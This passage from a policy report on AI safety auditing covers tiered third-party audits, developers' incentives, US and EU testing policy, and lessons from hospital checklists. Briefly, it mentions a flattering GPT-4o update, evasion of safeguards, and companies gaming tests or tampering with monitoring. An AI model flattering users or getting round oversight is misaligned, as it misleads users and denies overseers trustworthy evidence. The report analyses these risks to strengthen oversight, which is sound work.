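### Whether companies can test themselves

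*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers' own evaluations cannot ensure safety, however competent the staff. Developers want to launch, so they design tests to confirm that a model is ready. Their testers are mostly technically trained adults, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will use a chatbot. Developers also test mainly before release, while some harms, such as dependence on an AI companion, build up over months.

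Real cases support the concern about testers' backgrounds. In 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. The remedy is to use testers from a wider range of backgrounds, whether or not they work for the developer. A developer could hire child psychologists and specialists in aging itself, while an outside firm staffed by security researchers would have the same gap in expertise.

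Outsiders are also no better than developers at monitoring models after release. Brundage and colleagues describe current outside assessments as one-off "snapshots". Developers have the records of conversations between users and models, which is how OpenAI's researchers could compare their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its real behavior. An outside regulator does not guarantee monitoring either. Williams and Scurrell report that only 9 percent of the AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release.

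The argument about incentives is stronger, because hiring more people does not remove a company's desire to launch. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39 percent reported "undue pressure" from managers.

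AI developers can still test their own systems honestly. OpenAI's researchers, for example, reported that they had failed to predict the rise in replies that encouraged emotional reliance. But outsiders who see only a company's summary cannot tell an honest test from a flattering one, which is a good reason for outside checks even if most internal tests are sound.

Williams and Scurrell's other evidence is weaker. They point out that recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AI use also grew quickly in those years, so the counts do not show that each use became riskier, or that outside tests would have prevented the incidents. Williams and Scurrell also note that aviation, medicine and finance require independent oversight. This shows that other industries stopped relying on companies' own assurances, often after a disaster, but not how much harm the oversight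 prevented.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate test of one model can still be misleading. A company might run a more dangerous model internally, loosen a filter the week after the test, or protect its public product well but leave its model weights exposed. They define four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

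| Level | Time and cost | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system has no glaring problem, if the company's statements are true | The model has abilities the tests missed, or staff ignore written policy |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules for the launch | The problem lies in something the auditors did not sample, or the company is hiding it |
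| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no large undisclosed training runs and no major safety gaps | The company has tampered with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it has tried to cheat | Someone has invented a new way to avoid detection |

Suppose a company says that its model cannot help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 1 auditor might test the model for three weeks and report finding no such ability. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and confirm that the model on sale is the one examined. A level 3 auditor would track the company's computing power to check that it had not secretly trained another model. A level 4 auditor would assume that the company might forge its computing records, and would use tamper-evident hardware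 and surprise inspections.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and level 2 audits soon for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost $9 million, far less than the UK institute's annual budget.

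A shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger obstacle than money. Auditors may also avoid the riskiest models for fear that a company will sue them over a damaging report. Companies required to meet a fixed checklist may do so without becoming safer. The paper proposes formal credentials for auditors, legal protection for those who act in good faith, and a nonprofit that would inspect their work under government-approved standards.

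Auditors may also hesitate to criticize a company that pays them, for fear of losing a client. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay auditors instead, but concede that there is little evidence on which arrangement works best.

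Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that already test AI models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. But they acknowledge that auditing has limits and that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Full audits of AI developers have been endorsed, but only trials can show how much they would find.

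### Reasons to refuse an audit

Developers are right to worry about security, because a spy could steal a model's weights from an auditor who can copy them. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, use monitored computers and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Tests can also run inside sealed hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Security is therefore a good reason to restrict access to the weights of leading models, but a poor reason to refuse interviews or withhold records of how managers decided to launch a model.

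A related worry is that an auditor who works for several rivals could carry trade secrets between them. Companies already accept a similar risk when they show their financial records to accountants or potential buyers under confidentiality agreements. Some leakage of safety methods could even help, since developers do not always publish them. An auditor who had seen a good safeguard at one company could advise another to adopt something like it.

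Delay is a stronger objection to audits that must come before a launch. OpenAI has released new models weeks apart, so auditors who needed several months for each one would always be behind. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance and security once or twice a year, review launches and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to detect smaller changes. A yearly check on whether managers followed their own release rules would not delay any model. Audits still take staff time, so a company that volunteers for them bears an expense its rivals can avoid.

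Developers can also object that nobody has agreed on what a safe company looks like. Evaluators use different tests and passing standards, and often don't state those standards. This is partly a gap in knowledge, which more access for auditors would not close. But auditors don't need a theory of safety to check whether a company ran the tests it described, or whether the model it tested is the one it sells. When developers refuse such checks, the problem is adoption rather than knowledge. These checks still require specific promises, and Brundage and colleagues find many companies' claims about their safeguards too vague to verify.

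### What governments require and propose

According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. Because so few specialists are available, a company might search honestly and find nobody, or it might not search very hard. This requirement will therefore have more force as the supply of evaluators grows. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

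The United States has chosen voluntary testing. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, mainly so they can find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release.

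On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document or say what the tests would measure or when they would start, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country needs verifiable evidence, not just faith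 in institutions, before it accepts AI's high-stakes outputs.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. Unpublished government tests can still help a developer fix faults before a launch, but customers and insurers cannot tell whether the results were good or officials chose to overlook bad ones.

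## What has raised adoption, and what carries over to AI developers

The best evidence on how to get people to use a safety practice comes from hospitals, where researchers have counted infections and deaths before and after introducing one. AI developers have no comparable evidence. The best-known hospital success is a program in Michigan that reached most of the state's intensive care beds.

### Fewer infections in Michigan

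A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria can get into the blood through it. In the early 2000s, such infections may have killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States, although federal health officials already recommended ways to prevent them. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, set out to follow five of these recommendations consistently. Staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

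The program made these steps easier to follow and harder to skip. Units kept the supplies together in a cart and used a checklist. Staff stopped colleagues who missed a step, except in emergencies. Infection-control specialists counted infections, and each team saw its numbers every month. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the letter, 56 stocked it and 43 kept it in the carts.

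The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 within 18 months.

The researchers could not assign units at random, because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Also, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the program. But the 53 units with continuous records improved at least as much as the rest. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) also cites a later randomized trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the program improved faster than the general trend. The program as a whole is therefore a validated practice, but Pronovost and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so nobody knows how much the checklist contributed.

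England copied the program in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011. Infections fell to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, about the same as in Michigan, but units still waiting to join improved just as quickly. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 participating units and found that one had transformed its practices, five had strengthened existing efforts, and 11 had changed little. The government had promoted similar procedures since 2007, so English hospitals probably had less to gain. Some staff also saw the program as one more order from above and suspected that officials would use the infection figures against them. In Michigan, a university and the state hospital association ran the program, and the units met regularly to compare experiences.

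### A surgical checklist in eight cities and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested it at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi, comparing 3,733 patients treated before its introduction with 3,955 treated afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Teams completed all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked for 34.2 percent of patients before the change and 56.7 percent after it.

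Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after they introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but both changes could have been due to chance. Yet from July 2010 the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations.

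Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought the likely explanation was that the checklist "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team had helped develop the checklist, argued much the same in *When checklists work and when they don’t*, adding that the study was too small, that three months was too short, and that Ontario had not required team training. A program at 74 American veterans' hospitals that included a day of training had reduced deaths by 18 percent compared with other hospitals.

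Urbach and colleagues, in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), replied that critics rarely considered whether the checklist itself was less effective than people thought. The early studies only compared outcomes before and after its introduction, a design that often exaggerates benefits. The reported halving of deaths was also larger than the combined effect of the checklist's individual items.

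The Ontario figures are consistent with both views. The study's estimate for the odds of death ranged from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. That range excludes a halving of deaths but includes the 18 percent reduction at the veterans' hospitals. Ontario probably had less to gain, since its death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a later randomized trial in Norway that found fewer complications with the checklist.

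Two studies offer direct evidence that hospital records overstate use of the surgical safety checklist. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the operation began. Teams rarely held the final debriefing, but its boxes were always ticked. Nurses could be asked weeks later to explain an empty box as an error, and many believed they could only answer "yes". For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, researchers filmed 45 gynecological operations. Medical records indicated that teams had completed 89 percent of the checklist items, but the videos showed 47 percent.

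These hospitals had adopted the checklist largely in name only. Michigan's program was harder to fake because it measured success by counting infections rather than asking staff whether they had followed the steps.

### Designing practices with users and building them into the work

No similar study exists for AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies gaps in the evidence on how to encourage or enforce the use of safeguards and on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Whether the lessons from hospitals, lenders and parole boards apply to AI companies therefore has to be inferred.

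People are more willing to use a practice they have helped to shape. The federal parole board rejected a table from California but accepted one designed with its own members, and in experiments people preferred formulas they could adjust slightly. At an AI developer, safety staff could design tests together with the team building the model, which might avoid checklists that do not suit the product. But unlike the parole board, which gained nothing from a lenient table, a product team has a stake in the result, and if it helps set the pass mark it may choose one its model can easily reach. The team could help decide what to test and when, while someone else sets the pass mark.

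A practice also spreads more easily when it is part of the routine. Lenders' clerks filled in a scorecard for each application, and Michigan's carts put the antiseptic within reach. Physicians in Pittsburgh, however, had to take a worksheet from a dispenser, and did so for two of 71 patients. An AI developer can program its systems to test every new version of a model automatically and block a release if results are missing. This works only while the tests remain relevant. The steps that prevent catheter infections change little from year to year, but new models can have problems that the usual tests miss, as the flattering GPT-4o update did.

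### Feedback, law and buyers

Lenders could see which loans had failed, and Michigan's teams could see their infection counts. The typical unit that reported earlier figures had two infections in the three months before the program. If nothing had changed, it would have had about a 14 percent chance of having no infections in the next three months and a 2 percent chance of having none in the next six. A team could therefore tell fairly soon that it was improving.

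AI developers can give their staff similar feedback on common problems, as OpenAI's researchers did when they compared forecasts of GPT-5.4's behavior with its real behavior. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. They could count near misses, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but nobody knows how well these predict the risk of disaster. Michigan also had infection-control specialists from outside the units report the counts. A developer would lose this independent check if it let product teams count their own failures.

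The law can give companies another reason to adopt validated practices. Regulation B helped lenders defend validated credit scores against claims of discrimination. The nearest equivalents for AI are California's law on safety frameworks and the European Union's Code of Practice, and a future law could give developers that use sound tests some protection from lawsuits. But Regulation B could rely on accepted statistical methods and records of past loans. Nobody can yet define a sound test for catastrophic risk as precisely, so a law might protect companies for passing tests that reveal little about the risk. Liability could also backfire if lawyers advise staff not to put their doubts in writing.

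Buyers can demand evidence that the law does not require. Mortgage lenders had good reason to use credit scores once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended them. Brundage and colleagues expect that if it becomes clearer who must pay for harm caused by AI, businesses will similarly have a financial reason to prefer audited models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that business customers would benefit from developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, but that developers do not provide them.

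Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had great influence because they bought so many mortgages and bore losses on them. AI buyers have less influence. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers do not focus on business customers or even on releasing products, and not all sell to governments. Customers will also care most about their own losses. A bank may insist that a model keep its clients' data private, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less able to help a stranger build a weapon. An insurer that covered an attack with such a weapon would care, but it would have no past losses to base a premium on.

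### Written reasons for overriding a test

Federal parole examiners could depart from their guidelines if they explained why in writing, and some departures also needed another examiner's approval. An AI developer could apply a similar rule to releases. Suppose a company allows unsafe answers to at most 2 percent of 1,000 test prompts, and a new model gives 26, or 2.6 percent. The company could release the model only if a manager gave a written reason and a second person approved.

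The product lead who wants to launch the model would write the explanation. It should include the result, the reasons the launch is still justified, and a prediction that others can check. The lead might argue that the test prompts are much harsher than ordinary conversations, and predict no more than 20 unsafe replies per 100,000 in the first month.

The second approver should not report to the lead or earn a bonus for launching on time. A measured rate of 2.6 percent on 1,000 prompts means the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere in the range 1.6–3.6 percent, so it may be within the limit. To check whether the result was bad luck, the approver could first ask for 3,000 more prompts. If the rate stayed at 2.6 percent, the range would narrow to 2.1–3.1 percent, and the lead could no longer blame chance.

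Other people should read the explanation too. The staff who ran the test could spot claims that their data do not support, and after a month they could compare the lead's prediction with what happened. If the real rate was 45 per 100,000, the approver would have reason to be more skeptical next time. A board committee or outside auditor could review all the explanations once a year. Publishing a short version would also help, because people harmed by an AI model would normally never see the company's reasons, whereas prisoners could read and dispute the parole board's.

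This rule could become a formality, much as the surgical checklist did. An approver who refuses a launch will have to justify that to senior executives, while one who signs probably won't have to justify anything. If the company has already announced the launch date, the approver may feel unable to refuse. Leads may also learn which phrases get approved and paste them into every form.

Managers could also avoid the form by raising the limit to 3 percent before the test, or by repeating the test with new prompts until the model passed. A model with a true rate of 2.6 percent has about a 14 percent chance of passing each time, and about a 53 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To prevent this, the company would have to record every test and every change to the limit.

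An auditor could check how often the approver refused or delayed a launch and how long each decision took. If the approver signed all 40 of 40 forms within minutes of receiving them, probably nobody was reading them closely. Learning whether the overrides were wise would take longer, because a developer may release only a few major models, whereas the parole board held almost 6,000 initial hearings in half a year. Applying the rule to smaller updates would provide more cases. Even then, the rule would have applied to the GPT-4o update only if testers' doubts had counted as a bad result, because the scores were good.

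### Current proposals

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. They included scientists, government representatives and staff from leading AI developers. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It added that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them.

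One of their examples is AI-generated sexual abuse images. They consider the science of preventing these images comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as among the main obstacles, so this is largely an adoption gap. They also call for research into why organizations fail to apply existing safeguards. But as a research agenda, the document does not specify which incentives governments should create.

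Zhu makes a more specific proposal, which is to require developers to list each material change to their safety frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's framework shows why this might help. A footnote says that models derived from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards, but OpenAI's 12-item list of changes omits this. Such a list would reveal only what a company promises, but it would be harder to fake than checklist reporting, because anyone can compare two published documents, while only the people in an operating room know what the team did there.

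In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that organizations also share in advance how they would respond if prevention failed, including how they would decide what to do. Mengesha argues that organizations invest too little in such preparation because a few bear the cost of benefits that are widely shared. They could underinvest in sharing their plans for the same reason, so a government or industry body may need to organize it.

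### Would early standards lock in weak tests?

Critics can reasonably worry that standards written now would commit companies to poor tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 68 percent rely on single, isolated exchanges with a model. Only 38 percent explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A law that required today's benchmarks could leave companies checking one answer at a time while their customers use models as agents that work for hours. Ontario's experience also supports this worry. Leape thought regulation works best when "a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm", and that surgical checklists had not reached that point.

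Regulators can avoid much of this problem by setting rules for how companies test and leaving the choice of test open. Regulation B, for example, required lenders to validate their scores but didn't specify which score to use. A similar AI rule could require error bars, a record of every test run and written reasons for overrides, all of which would remain useful when the tests changed. The objection applies much more strongly to a law that sets a permanent pass mark on a particular benchmark.

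### Would uneven adoption slow only the careful companies?

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would pull ahead. The same argument could apply to any costly safety practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research standards, such as letting skeptical outsiders try to reproduce a company's safety results. Some people go further and fear that careful companies will slow down each time researchers recommend a new safeguard, investors will move their money to faster rivals, and the most reckless company will end up in the lead.

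How much competition matters depends on how much time a practice takes, and it is a poor excuse for refusing quick ones. Error bars take seconds to calculate. If a written override added a full day to releases seven weeks apart, it would take up about 2 percent of the time between them. A company is unlikely to lose its place in the industry over that delay, and it may save time if the review prevents a faulty launch.

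The objection is a better reason to refuse a delay of several months, but in that case it supports requiring the same delay of every company. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests a smaller step, which is for conferences and journals that publish safety research to require authors to supply everything needed to reproduce their results. This rule would treat all authors alike but have little effect on a company that publishes almost nothing.
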